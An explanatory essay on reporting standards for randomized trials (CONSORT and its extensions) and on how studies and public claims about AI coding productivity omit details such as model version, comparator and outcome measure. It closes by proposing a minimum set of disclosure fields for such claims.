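
To assign patients fairly, researchers have to produce a random order and hide it from whoever enrols the patients. Hiding the order is called allocation concealment. Suppose a doctor who believes in a new drug can see that the next place is in the placebo group. The doctor may delay enrolling a patient who seems likely to do well until a place in the drug group comes up. The drug group then ends up with healthier patients, and the drug looks better than it is, even though the order was random.

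*Methodological quality and bias in randomised controlled trials* (Schulz, 1994) examined how 206 trials in obstetrics and gynaecology journals reported their assignment of patients. In *Empirical evidence of bias* (1995), Schulz and colleagues measured how much these details mattered by comparing the results of trials that reported adequate concealment of the assignment with the results of the rest. They used 250 trials from 33 meta-analyses on pregnancy and childbirth.

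The comparison uses odds ratios. The odds of a bad outcome are the number of patients who have it divided by the number who don't, and the odds ratio is the odds with treatment divided by the odds without. If a flaw exaggerates the odds ratio by 41%, the trial reports 0.59 times the correct ratio. The last column below applies this to a hypothetical treatment that has no effect, for a condition in which 20% of untreated patients have a bad outcome.

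| Feature of the trial | Exaggeration of the odds ratio | The useless treatment seems to cut the risk from 20% to |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate concealment | 41% | 13% |
| Concealment not described, or only partly | 30% | 15% |
| Not double-blind (patients or staff could know who got what) | 17% | 17% |

The middle row matters most for reporting standards. These reports didn't make clear whether the researchers had hidden the order, yet the exaggeration was almost as large as in trials where the researchers clearly hadn't hidden it properly. Readers therefore have some reason to suspect inadequate concealment when a report doesn't describe it.

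Poor reporting also limited the study itself. Trials that reported excluding patients after random assignment showed no larger effects than others, but Schulz and colleagues warned that incomplete reports might explain this. If researchers drop patients without mentioning it, their trial looks like one with no exclusions.

The exact percentages are probably too high for medicine as a whole. *Assessing the risk of bias in randomized controlled trials*, a review of dentistry trials, cites a later analysis of 804 trials in which a lack of concealment exaggerated effects by 17% on average (9% for objective outcomes and 31% for subjective ones). *A new large-scale meta-epidemiological study on bias in randomized trials* (Savovic, Turner and colleagues, 2015) analysed 2,815 trials and found that effects were exaggerated by about 9% where the method of producing the random order was poor or unclear.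 The gap between objective and subjective outcomes is a problem for claims about AI, since a person's own estimate of the time they saved is highly subjective.

### CONSORT from 1996 to 2025

Two efforts in 1994 to improve trial reports led to CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), which an international group of trial researchers, statisticians, epidemiologists and journal editors published in 1996. The 2001 version had 22 items and came with a long companion document that explained each item and gave examples of good reporting. The 2010 version had 25 items, and the current one, from April 2025, has 30. Since 2013 a related guideline, SPIRIT, has covered protocols, the plans researchers write before a trial starts.

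Other fields of health research followed. The EQUATOR Network, which promotes reporting guidelines, had collected more than 200 of them by 2013, according to *The evolution of assessing bias in Cochrane systematic reviews of interventions*.

To choose the current items, Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (*CONSORT 2025 statement*, 2025) collected published criticism of the 2010 list, evidence on what biases trial results, and suggestions from people who had written related guidelines. They then put possible changes to an online panel in three rounds of voting, called a Delphi survey. Participants, 317 in the first round and 290 in the last, rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed with including each item. Thirty invited experts discussed the results over two days in March 2023, with anonymous polls where opinions differed, and a smaller group settled the wording.

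Some items, such as allocation concealment, rest on strong evidence about bias. Others rest more on the panel's judgement of what readers need. For example, authors now have to say whether patients helped to design the trial, which mainly helps readers judge how relevant the trial is to patients. Of the 317 panellists, 198 were statisticians, epidemiologists or other methods experts and only 17 were patient representatives, so a list drawn up by patients might look different. Other items added in 2025 cover how researchers looked for harms, how they handled missing data, and what treatment each group actually received.

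Authors submit the completed checklist with their paper and note where each item appears, so editors can easily find gaps. CONSORT also includes a flow diagram with the number of participants at enrolment, assignment, follow-up and analysis. A diagram for METR's first trial of AI tools would start with the 51 developers who expressed interest and end with the 16 in the results. One for the second trial would need the number who declined to take part, which METR didn't publish.

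### What a reader can judge from one item

One CONSORT item covers the eligibility criteria, the rules for who could take part in a trial. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* gives a shoulder pain trial as a good example. The researchers recruited adults at 20 British hospital trusts whose pain came from a rotator cuff disorder that had begun within the past six months. They excluded anyone who had already had an injection or physiotherapy for it in that time, or whose doctors were considering surgery.

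If a family doctor's patient has had shoulder pain for two years and has already tried physiotherapy, the doctor can see from the report that the trial included no one similar. The treatment might still work for this patient, but the trial is weak evidence that it will. If the report had said only "adults with shoulder pain", the doctor would have had no reason to doubt that the result applied.

Eligibility criteria determine whom a trial's result is about. They don't affect whether the comparison within the trial is fair, because researchers apply them before random assignment. The same document advises authors to report how they recruited participants, such as through referrals or advertisements, because people who volunteer may differ from those referred by a doctor. The trials of AI tools had the same problem with developers who didn't want to work without AI.

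### Guidelines for smaller claims

Most people who write about using AI at work haven't run a trial with two groups. Three other medical guidelines fit their work more closely.

CARE, first published in 2013, is for case reports, in which a doctor describes what happened to one patient. The doctor gives the patient's history, diagnosis, treatment and follow-up, including anything that went wrong, and sets out the main events on a timeline. Where possible, the report includes the patient's own view. The jsdom maintainer's essay does much of this for a programmer, giving the project's history, the tools used, the time taken and how the work felt. But even a complete report covers only one case, which somebody thought worth writing up, and CARE can't correct for the cases that went unreported.

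TIDieR (2014) is a 12-item template for describing a treatment. *Impact of an online writing aid tool for writing a randomized trial* (Barnes, Boutron and colleagues, 2015) cites findings that more than 30% of trial reports lacked the detail a doctor would need to use the treatment. Under TIDieR, authors state what they provided, who delivered it, where, how often and for how long, whether they adapted it to individuals, and how closely the delivery matched the plan. The last item is easy to overlook with AI tools. A company might report that it "gave developers Copilot" even if, as at Microsoft, many ignored the offer.

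CONSORT 2025 has a similar item on delivery. It also requires authors to report what other care each group received during the trial. The equivalent for AI would be to report which other AI tools the control group used, which greatly affects how one should read the trial of Claude Code among social scientists.

CENT, from 2015, extends CONSORT to trials on a single patient, who alternates between treatments over several periods. It asks researchers to report the planned number, length and order of the periods, any gap between them, and the result for each period. Researchers also explain how they dealt with carry-over, the effects of one treatment that last into the next period. A programmer who flips a coin before each of 20 tasks to decide whether to use AI is running this kind of trial. Carry-over could be a problem there too, since someone who lets an agent write a module on Monday may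 be slow to change it by hand on Tuesday because they never learned how it works. With all 20 results, a reader could also check whether the apparent gain is larger than the usual variation between tasks.

### What medicine added for AI

In September 2020, *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* introduced CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items to CONSORT for trials of AI systems. Its developers put 29 candidate items to 103 people in two rounds of voting, settled the list at a meeting of 31 people, and tried it out with 34 people. Trial reports must include the version of the algorithm, the skills and instructions that users need, the setting in which people use the system, and what happens to the system's inputs and outputs.

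A drug keeps its formula, but a company can change an AI system without renaming it, so a result may apply to a version that hospitals can no longer buy. How people used the output matters just as much. Suppose a hospital gives doctors software that flags possible tumours, and patients do no better. The software may have missed the tumours, or the doctors may have ignored correct flags. A better model would help in the first case but probably not in the second.

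DECIDE-AI covers an earlier stage, when doctors first use a system with real patients on a small scale. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, 151 experts from 20 stakeholder groups helped develop it. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reprints the checklist, which has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. The checklist covers the intended users, where the system fits into patients' care, and how people work with it in practice (human factors). *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, a review of AI in cancer treatment, recommends documenting from the start, before a model has proved accurate, how doctors review, override or act on its recommendations.

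*Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* checked 65 trials published after CONSORT-AI came out. The median trial reported 90% of the guideline's items. Only 10 trials reported using the guideline, and only 3 of the 52 journals endorsed or required it, so CONSORT-AI probably deserves little credit for that figure. The trial reports often left out the algorithm's version and how to get access to the system or its code. A reader who doesn't know the version can't tell whether the result applies to the current product, however many other items the report covers.

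### Journals that endorse CONSORT

In *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012) combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. They counted a journal as endorsing CONSORT if it had published an editorial in support, recommended it in its instructions to authors, or required a completed checklist. Trials in endorsing journals had more complete reports than trials in other journals on 25 of 27 measures, and five of these differences were statistically significant at the 1% level.

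Reports in endorsing journals were 1.81 times as likely to describe allocation concealment adequately (99% interval 1.25 to 2.61). If 30% of reports elsewhere did so, about 54% in endorsing journals would. They were also about 1.6 times as likely to explain how the researchers produced the random order and how they chose the number of patients. But they were no better at describing the treatment itself (ratio 1.00, interval 0.95 to 1.05), a gap that TIDieR addressed two years later.

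None of the evaluations was a randomized trial, so endorsement may not be the cause. Journals with careful editors may be more likely both to endorse CONSORT and to insist on good reports. Three of the five people who wrote the review also led the CONSORT group, though they disclosed this and the low or unclear quality of many evaluations. *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research* describes a separate, inconclusive review of nine other guidelines.

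Reports also remained poor long after 1996. Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting*, cite a sample of 616 trials from December 2006. Of these, 75% didn't report how they concealed the allocation, 66% didn't report how they produced the random order, and 47% didn't define their main outcome. *The effect of the CONSORT statement* cites a 2009 sample in which only 56% of reports included a flow diagram.

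One likely reason is that journals often endorse a guideline with only a sentence in their instructions to authors. Turner and colleagues couldn't find out how many journals checked whether authors had followed CONSORT, because too few described their procedures.

### Trials of ways to enforce it

Researchers have since tested several ways to get authors to follow the guidelines, mostly in randomized trials. These methods differed in who was involved and at what stage of writing.

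Barnes and colleagues tested guidance given while people write the first draft. They gave each of 41 graduate students the protocol of a real trial and four hours to write six parts of its methods section. For three randomly chosen parts, an online tool called COBWEB showed the students the relevant CONSORT items, a list of details to include and an example. Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025), in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, tested a similar idea with researchers who were about to write up their own studies. They emailed one group templates with built-in guidance and the control group only a recommendation of which guideline to use.

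Other teams worked with journals. Hopewell and colleagues had editors at 46 journals send authors a link to a website, WebCONSORT, when asking for revisions. On the site, half of the authors could generate a checklist for their exact type of trial. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) describes two trials, one on reports of results and one on protocols, in which peer reviewers were emailed a list of ten items to check.

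Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, used the most demanding method. A researcher who knew CONSORT well checked eight items in each paper submitted to BMJ Open and listed what was missing. The editor then included the list in the letter asking authors for revisions.

The table gives completeness as a percentage of the maximum score. Each team scored different items, so the differences within rows are more informative than the percentages themselves.

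| Trial | Help given | Papers analysed | With help | Without | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes and colleagues | Prompts while students wrote | 41 | 71% | 50% | 21 (15 to 27) |
| Blanco and colleagues | Expert's list in the editor's letter | 24 | 88% | 71% | 18 (4 to 32), adjusted for first drafts |
| Struthers and colleagues | Template for authors | 37 | 57% | 50% | 7 (−5 to 18) |
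| Hopewell and colleagues | Custom checklist at revision | 197 | 51% | 47% | 4 (−2 to 10) |
| Speich and colleagues, results | Reminder to peer reviewers | 243 | 69% | 67% | 3 (−3 to 8) |
| Speich and colleagues, protocols | Reminder to peer reviewers | 178 | 46% | 46% | 1 (−5 to 6) |

Help seems to have worked when it was hard to ignore. The students wrote in a supervised session with the prompts in front of them, and the authors in Blanco's trial had a letter from an editor who could still reject their paper. In the other trials, authors could leave the template or checklist unused, and reviewers could skip the email. Barnes and colleagues also cite a study that found an immediate improvement in journals that actively enforced the CONSORT guideline for abstracts.

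This explanation is plausible but not well tested, because both clear successes came from small trials in unusual conditions. The scorers in the COBWEB trial looked for the same kinds of detail that the prompts listed, which favours the tool. Even so, the students without prompts did about as well as the papers on the same trials published in leading medical journals, and the students with prompts did better. In Blanco's trial, the journal rejected 6 of the 24 papers before revision, so the researchers had to estimate their final scores.

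The failures are also inconclusive. Only 37 of the 130 researchers in the template trial sent back a manuscript, and the interval includes a gain of up to 18 points. The WebCONSORT trial excluded 39% of its manuscripts, mostly because they weren't reports of randomized trials. Of the remaining authors, more than a fifth chose the wrong extra checklist or missed one they needed. The reminders to peer reviewers failed more clearly, since both intervals rule out a gain of more than about eight points.

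Effective enforcement takes a lot of expert time. Blanco's expert took an average of 87 minutes per paper to check eight items, and the full checklist now has 30. BMJ Open already required authors to submit a completed checklist, but its editors sometimes sent papers out for review without one.

### Better reports and better research

A report can improve without any change in the research. Researchers who never concealed the allocation can say so, and the trial is as biased as before. Dechartres, Trinquart and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution of poor reporting and inadequate methods over time*, tried to separate reporting from methods in 20,920 trials that Cochrane reviewers, who combine medical studies, had already assessed. They counted a trial as poorly reported when the reviewer couldn't tell what the researchers had done, and as inadequate when the reviewer could tell and judged the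 method likely to cause bias.

| | Random order, 1986–1990 | Random order, 2011–2014 | Concealment, 1986–1990 | Concealment, 2011–2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear | 69.1% | 31.2% | 70.1% | 44.6% |
| Clearly inadequate | 4.6% | 3.2% | 9.8% | 6.4% |
| Clearly adequate | 26.3% | 65.6% | 20.1% | 49.0% |
| Inadequate, among clear reports only | 14.8% | 4.6% | 32.7% | 11.6% |

Reporting clearly improved, but it is harder to tell whether the methods did, because some reports left unclear how the trial produced its random order. In the early period, between 4.6% and 73.7% of trials did this inadequately, depending on how many of the unclear ones did. In the later period, the range was 3.2% to 34.4%. The ranges overlap, so these figures alone don't prove that the methods improved.

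There are reasons to think that methods did improve. Schulz and colleagues found that trials with unclear reports of concealment exaggerated effects almost as much as trials with inadequate concealment, which suggests that many of the unclear trials used poor methods. If so, unclear reports became rarer partly because researchers began to conceal allocation properly. A checklist could also encourage this, since researchers who know that a journal will ask about concealment have a reason to arrange it in advance. On the other hand, researchers may just have learned which words reviewers look for. Most of the Chinese trials described as randomized weren't, which shows that this can happen on a large scale.

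Vinkers, Lamberink and colleagues used software to assess far more trials in *The methodological quality of 176,620 randomized controlled trials* (2021). Between 1990–1995 and 2010–2018, the average estimated risk of bias fell from 63% to 51% for concealment and from 54% to 36% for the random order. The software groups unclear methods with inadequate ones, so the fall could reflect clearer reporting, better methods or both. The software also agreed with human reviewers on only about 63% to 80% of judgements, depending on the type of bias.

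Nobody can credit CONSORT with the whole improvement, either. Over the same period, the share of trials that gave a registration number rose from 0.4% to 47%, while the share that mentioned CONSORT rose from 1% to 20%. Training, ethics committees and funders' rules may also have changed.

### What posts and company announcements lack

Medicine's modest progress depended partly on journals that could refuse to publish. In Blanco's trial, all 18 sets of authors whom BMJ Open invited to revise their papers did so on time, presumably because they wanted to be published there. A programmer can post about a tenfold speedup without anyone's approval, and a company decides what goes into its own announcements. When Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its staff were about four times as productive with AI, no editor could require the company to include the wording of the question before publishing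 the figure.

Many leading journals also require medical researchers to register trials in advance, which lets readers compare the plan with the report. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* describes a comparison of 102 trials with their protocols, in which 62% of the reports had changed, added or dropped at least one main outcome. In another 48 trials, the figure was 40%. None of the 150 reports mentioned such a change.

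Companies rarely announce in advance how they will measure AI's usefulness. A firm could survey its staff, count merged code and time a set of tasks, then publish whichever result looked best, and readers wouldn't know about the other two. Medical registries wouldn't necessarily solve this. ClinicalTrials.gov and another registry at first refused both of Speich's trials because the trials didn't measure anyone's health, and trials of AI at work normally wouldn't either. Researchers can use general registries instead, such as the Open Science Framework, where Speich and colleagues had already registered both trials. The team that gave social scientists Claude Code also registered its outcomes in advance, though few people would do this for a blog post.

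The lack of shared outcomes may be the hardest problem to fix. Doctors can count deaths, and many conditions have standard scales with a known smallest change that matters. After new evidence on one such scale, researchers running two eczema trials lowered that threshold from 3 points to 2.5 and raised the planned number of patients from 200 to 303 per trial to detect the smaller change. Researchers who study programmers have no comparable scale for the value of a day's work. They use hours, pull requests, lines of code or people's own estimates. With complete reports, readers could see that METR's 19% slowdown and Anthropic's eightfold increase measure different things, but they still couldn't convert one into the other.

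## What AI studies leave out, and the rules written for them

Studies of programmers' use of AI are hard to compare because researchers measure so many different things. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, a review by three researchers at Leipzig University, covers 45 papers and industry reports. The reviewers counted 187 distinct measures in them, and a typical paper used about five.

Twenty-seven of the papers were intended as productivity studies. The reviewers added the other 18 because those papers covered outcomes in SPACE, a framework that divides developers' productivity into satisfaction and well-being, performance, activity, communication and collaboration, and efficiency and flow. The productivity papers mostly measured time, code and activity in repositories. Only three papers measured stress, fatigue or discomfort, and none counted them as part of productivity. If AI makes work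 slower but less tiring, as it may have for some of Becker's developers, a study that measures only hours will show only the slowdown.

The total of 187 depends partly on which measures the reviewers judged to be the same. They counted "volume of code changes" and "lines of code added" as one measure, but counted the time until a colleague approves a pull request and the time until someone merges it as two.

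Grouping them wouldn't make the results comparable. Time is the most common category, but some researchers timed tasks directly, some asked people to rate their speed on a scale, and others drew conclusions from interviews. Readers can usually compare only whether time went up or down, so the reviewers decided not to pool the results into one average. Maier and colleagues did calculate an average, but from a much narrower set of studies.

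### The context around a result

The reviewers also looked for contextual factors, such as a developer's experience, that might explain a result. They found 44 across the 27 productivity papers. The median paper discussed one, and 12 papers discussed none. The most common were developers' experience (six papers), experience with AI tools (four) and the complexity of the task or project (four). Thirty-eight of the 44 came up only once.

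The trial by Becker and colleagues accounts for 21 of the 44 factors, and they also examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown they found. If the reviewers adopted that list, the 44 include factors that Becker and colleagues found evidence against, such as an unfamiliar editor. The 44 would then be the factors researchers have considered, whether or not they matter.

Becker and colleagues had a special reason to look for explanations, since hardly anyone had expected a slowdown. A team that finds the speedup it expected may not ask what caused it. But a speedup needs explaining just as much, because an employer with older code or more experienced staff has to know whether to expect the same result.

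The evidence is thin even on how developers' experience affects the benefit. The reviewers write that juniors seem to benefit more and cite five papers, but one of them, Becker's, had no junior developers. For seniors, some papers found smaller gains, while others found no significant effect, a loss, or gains only for experienced developers.

The median of one understates how much the papers report about their participants and tasks, because the reviewers counted a factor only if a paper explicitly linked it to a productivity result. A paper could give every participant's years of experience and still score zero, even though such details can help a reader decide whether a result applies elsewhere.

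### Why most results look positive

The reviewers classified 167 results from the productivity papers as positive, negative, mixed or no effect. They used a different method for each way of reporting:

- If a paper gave a statistical test, they went by whether the result was significant.
- If it gave the shares of people who answered in different ways, they took the largest group, or "mixed" if two groups were within five percentage points.
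- If it only described a tendency, such as interviewees mostly feeling faster, they accepted the description.

The table divides the same 167 results in two ways, first by how the papers reported them and then by what they measured.

| Results | Number | Positive | No effect | Negative | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Described tendencies | 54 | 82% | 6% | 13% | 0% |
| Shares of answers | 37 | 57% | 30% | 0% | 14% |
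| Statistical tests | 76 | 54% | 32% | 13% | 1% |
| People's perceptions | 90 | 71% | 17% | 7% | 6% |
| Objective measures | 77 | 55% | 30% | 14% | 1% |

Described tendencies were positive far more often than tested effects but negative just as often, so the whole difference is in how often results showed no effect. Researchers who interview people may not write about topics on which no tendency emerged. The coding probably also adds to the gap, because it appears to count a gain that isn't statistically significant as no effect. Under that rule, the 18% increase in pull requests at Accenture would count as no effect only because the estimate was so imprecise.

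The rows for perceptions and objective measures mostly describe different outcomes in different studies, so the 16-percentage-point gap between them doesn't show that people exaggerate by that amount. Developers may honestly report that they feel more productive while their repositories contain more recorded bugs. To measure exaggeration, researchers have to compare people's estimates with measurements of the same work, as Becker and colleagues did.

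The percentages also don't account for the size of the effect or the study. A 1% saving counts the same as a 50% saving, and the studies ranged from 5 participants to 88,022. Some papers contributed several results, which are likely to be similar, so the reviewers call their statistical comparisons exploratory. One person did most of the coding and discussed doubtful cases with a colleague.

The developers in these papers often criticised the tools even when they reported gains. Five of the eight results on how people assessed the AI were negative, mostly because it produced wrong code or invented facts. A tool that is often wrong can still save time if its mistakes are quick to spot.

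### Guidelines for research with language models

Software researchers have begun to write their own reporting rules. The broadest set here is *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* by Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), who modelled their checklist on CONSORT. As one reason for the rules, they cite a check of 85 conference papers that relied on language models. Of the 18 that used OpenAI's models and supplied their code or data, only five supplied enough to run, and the original results could not be fully reproduced for any of the five.

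The eight guidelines ask researchers to:

1. Declare that they used a language model, and for what.
2. Report the model's version, settings and any customisation.
3. Describe the prompts and the system around the model.
4. Publish logs of the sessions, including the model's use of other tools.
5. Use suitable baselines, benchmarks and metrics.
6. Include an open model as a baseline.
7. Check the model's output against human judgement.
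8. Explain the study's limitations and what they did about them.

Each guideline separates required items ("must") from recommended ones ("should"). The required items are mostly disclosures, such as the exact model or tool, the settings the researchers chose and the date of the study. The recommended items more often concern method, such as which baselines to include. Researchers may depart from these if they have a good reason, and should briefly state it if the departure could weaken the study.

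The work began with a session at a research meeting in Barcelona in 2024, which led to a position paper. A group then formed at a symposium in Copenhagen and met every two weeks. At least two people worked on each guideline, and the others reviewed it. All 22 contributors had to read the full text and confirm that they supported every recommendation. They then invited comments from outside experts and revised the text again after a journal's peer review. The process was thorough, but it mainly records agreement among people who had chosen to write guidelines. By comparison, some 300 people voted on the items for CONSORT 2025.

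Most of the guidance concerns models that researchers use as instruments, for instance to label bug reports, or build into new tools. Only one of the seven study types it covers is about how software engineers use AI. For that type, researchers must state which models the participants used and under what conditions. They must also publish the full logs unless these would identify people or reveal confidential information, in which case a summary is enough. Company code is usually confidential, so many workplace studies could probably use the exception.

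These rules would help with some problems in the productivity evidence. With exact model versions, for example, Maier and colleagues could have tried to compare models. Baltes and colleagues also require researchers to describe the standing instructions they gave an agent, such as a file that sets out a project's conventions. Someone using the same model with such a file might need to make fewer corrections than the jsdom maintainer did, and a report that named only the model would hide that difference.

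### How often papers follow such rules

Korn, Metzger and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering*, took a different approach to writing guidelines. They checked what 286 papers from three leading software conferences reported about their prompts. They also asked people who review papers for those conferences what they expected to see, and used 89 of the answers. From the answers they derived 11 items, of which they class seven as essential:

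| Item | Papers that reported it | Reviewers who called it essential |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the model | 92% | 98% |
| Exact version of the model | 16% | 82% |
| Description of the prompts and their structure | 66% | 88% |
| Exact wording of the prompts | 58% | 69% |
| Prompting techniques | 62% | 62% |
| Prompts as a possible threat to the findings | 22% | 61% |
| Reasons for the wording or structure | 51% | 55% |

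The median paper followed about five of the 11 items, and adherence improved only slightly over the years. Most of the papers probably date from mid-2024 or earlier, so current practice may be better.

Both guidelines require researchers to give the exact model version and the prompts, but they disagree about whether researchers must explain why they wrote a prompt as they did. Korn and colleagues require an explanation, although only a small majority of reviewers considered it essential. Baltes and colleagues only recommend one, and tell reviewers not to expect a reason for every word. Recommending it seems more sensible, since people often arrive at a prompt by trial and error, and an explanation written afterwards may be made up.

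A survey of reviewers can show which items they want reported, but not whether an item affects the results. In medicine, there is evidence that allocation concealment does, but nobody has shown that AI studies with incomplete reports find larger gains. There is some evidence that prompts matter for models working alone. Baltes and colleagues cite a study in which changing only the format of a prompt shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

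How much the exact prompts matter also depends on the work. If a program sends the same prompt to a model 10,000 times, the wording is a central part of the method. A programmer who works with an agent for a week types hundreds of different messages, and most readers would learn less from reading them all than from a short description of how the programmer divided the work with the agent.

*LLM-Assisted Empirical Software Engineering* (Gomes, Selb and colleagues, April 2026) checked for nine transparency items in 50 papers, again ones in which researchers used models as research tools. The papers covered 69 such tasks. For every task, they said that the researchers had used a model and what it did, as expected, because the review selected papers on that basis. They gave the model's version for 65 tasks. Prompts were also relatively common, as was some human check of the output, though fewer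 papers explained how that check worked. The papers gave the model's settings for more than half of the tasks, in 11 cases only in separate files. They rarely gave the date of the experiment or compared the model with an open one.

Gomes and colleagues' count of 65 out of 69 is 94%, far above the 16% that Korn and colleagues found for exact versions. The two groups examined different papers, and they probably also defined "version" differently. Korn and colleagues accepted only a specific release, such as one with a date, and didn't count "gpt-3.5" as a version. Gomes and colleagues may have been less strict. They later list model versions among the details that papers often omit or report incompletely, which is hard to reconcile with their own count. A rule requiring papers to report the version therefore needs an example of what qualifies, or honest people will disagree about whether a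 report complies.

### Several meanings of "uplift"

Even the word for the gain lacks an agreed meaning. METR's three measures all concern the productivity of people who use AI. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, published in May 2026, found that other organisations use "uplift" for quite different things:

- The research organisation RAND uses it for any increase in human performance from access to AI.
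- The UK AI Safety Institute uses it for how much AI could help malicious people carry out harmful tasks.
- Anthropic has used it in a similar way, for risks such as biological weapons, without defining how to measure it.
- OpenAI has used it, though rarely, for improvements in a model's own performance from one version to the next.

"An uplift of 2" could therefore mean that an engineer produces twice as much, that a novice is twice as likely to complete a dangerous laboratory procedure, or that a new model solves twice as many test problems on its own. Anthropic's use is especially confusing because its system card for Mythos Preview also applies the word to staff productivity. The word also implies improvement, as Kelly and colleagues point out, but AI's effect can be zero or negative.

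Kelly and colleagues offer 33 guidelines for randomized trials of how AI affects people. Several address problems in the trials of AI at work. Researchers have to describe the control condition, track which AI tools each group really uses, and count the people they screened, enrolled and analysed. They also have to disclose free access to a model as a form of support. These rules would have made METR's second trial and the trial of Claude Code among social scientists easier to judge.

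Many of the 33 guidelines go beyond reporting and cover how to run a trial. One sets a stricter standard of evidence for new claims about AI's effects. Researchers usually call a result significant if a difference at least that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time when AI has no effect. Kelly and colleagues lower this threshold to 0.5%, with exceptions for direct replications and very large trials registered in advance.

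Judging by the published intervals, the probability is about 0.1% for Peng's trial and 3% for Becker's. Peng's trial, which timed work on a toy web server, would pass the stricter standard, and Becker's, which used real tasks from large projects, would not. That is a reasonable judgment of how precise the two estimates are, but a reader who accepted only results that pass would rely on the less realistic task. Kelly and colleagues guard against this by treating precision and realism as separate questions and by asking for effect sizes and intervals rather than a pass or fail.

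The guidelines acknowledge that they would be demanding for small teams and that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research. They also don't cover surveys, usage logs or comparisons of a company with its own past, the sources of most claims about current AI.

### Measuring use and disclosing it

*Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), a programme based at Virginia State University that aims to test AI in conditions closer to everyday use. FRAME plans to have thousands of people work remotely through realistic scenarios with commercial AI systems. Software would log whether they use the AI's answer, override it or go back to their old way of working. Participants would also describe what happened, including where they got confused or gave up.

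A script would run the same scenarios on the AI system with no person involved. The difference between the scripted runs and the runs with participants shows how much performance depends on the people using the system. Suppose a transport company wants to automate messages to passengers about delays. If the scripted runs go well but participants keep rewriting the messages, the company has learned that people have to check the system's output, which a test of the model alone would not have shown.

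FRAME would publish the results as six groups of indicators:

- who uses a system, and how much
- how it fits into tasks, including errors, repeated work and added burden
- how well it works for different groups of people
- early signs of harm
- value to the organisation
- wider effects on culture and society

Several of these are missing from most productivity studies. But Schwartz and Waters mostly describe plans, so the programme's value isn't yet known. Its participants would work through scenarios that FRAME and its sponsors had designed, not through their own jobs, so the results would depend on who chose the scenarios, as with the set tasks in the early Copilot trials. Comparing people who use an AI system with scripted runs of the same system also can't show how long the work would have taken without AI.

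The University of Göttingen's *What Are AI Usage Cards?* describes a card as a form on which researchers disclose how they used AI in a paper, thesis or grant application. The cards therefore have a different purpose and do not fill the gap. Each has four sections: the project and its tools, methods and experiments, writing and presentation, and ethics and limitations. Researchers name the tool and version, say which tasks they used it for, and explain how they checked the output. The card records no judgement about whether using AI was good or bad.

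The card doesn't measure whether AI helped. A researcher could truthfully write that a particular model suggested labels for 2,000 abstracts and that two people checked every one, and the card would be complete even if checking took longer than labelling the abstracts by hand. Someone who wants to report a time saving could reuse the entries for the tool, the task and the checking, but would have to add a comparison with the time the work takes without AI.

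### What the rules don't ask of practitioners

None of these schemes is written for a programmer who posts about a tenfold speedup or a company that announces one. Baltes and colleagues write for researchers, Korn and colleagues cover prompts in research papers, and Kelly and colleagues cover randomized trials. FRAME is a testing programme, and AI Usage Cards disclose the use of AI in scholarly work. A standard for practitioners' claims may exist elsewhere, perhaps within a company or a trade body, but none of the schemes described here requires practitioners to state even basic details such as the model, the comparator or the outcome measure.

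A practitioner could still borrow from them. The table pairs some of the gaps in the evidence with the rules that come closest to filling them.

| What readers couldn't tell | Closest rule |
|---|---|
| Which exact models several studies in Maier's meta-analysis tested | Baltes and colleagues, and Korn and colleagues, require the version |
| How many developers refused to join METR's second trial | Kelly and colleagues ask for counts of people at each stage |
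| Which tools the social scientists in the control group used throughout the trial | Kelly and colleagues ask researchers to track actual use |
| What Anthropic asked its staff before reporting a fourfold gain | Kelly and colleagues ask for all study materials, but only in trials |
| Whether a speedup covers old tasks, new tasks or a fixed list | None in Kelly's 33 guidelines, Korn's 11 items or the four sections of an AI Usage Card |
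| How many other jobs went badly before someone posted about a good one | None in the same three |

The last two rows concern some of the largest distortions in claims about AI's usefulness. Kelly and colleagues require researchers to choose a main outcome in advance, so a careful team would probably notice that it must choose between old and new tasks. But a team could choose "time saved on the tasks people completed" and follow all 33 guidelines without mentioning that people would have skipped half of those tasks without AI.

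Trials also need a rule about unreported jobs less, because the researchers count every task that enters the study. Someone who posts about one success has no such count. Even in a trial, though, counting only participants would miss any tasks that developers withheld, as some did in METR's second trial.

A standard for practitioners also has to be easy to follow. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Evaluation Cards* with a different kind of claim, AI models' scores on benchmark tests. They note that people have rarely adopted documentation that requires filling in new forms, so their system collects most of its information automatically from existing sources. When they applied it to about 100,000 published results, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the score.

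Coding tools could supply some of the details needed to assess claims about usefulness. A coding agent's log may already contain the model's version, the dates and the length of each session, and a tool could attach these to a post or report automatically. The user would still have to add an estimate of what they would otherwise have done with the time, since only they can make it.

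## A minimum set of fields for comparable claims

Someone who posts about a tenfold speedup could fill in the ten fields below in a few minutes, and the answers would explain many of the apparent contradictions between claims about AI. The fields are a proposal that no journal, company or professional body has adopted, and nobody has tested whether they help.

A field belongs in the minimum set if leaving it out could make two honest claims seem to conflict, or to agree, when they don't. Many other details can affect a result, but a list of them all would be too long to use. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* found 44 contextual factors in studies of programmers alone.

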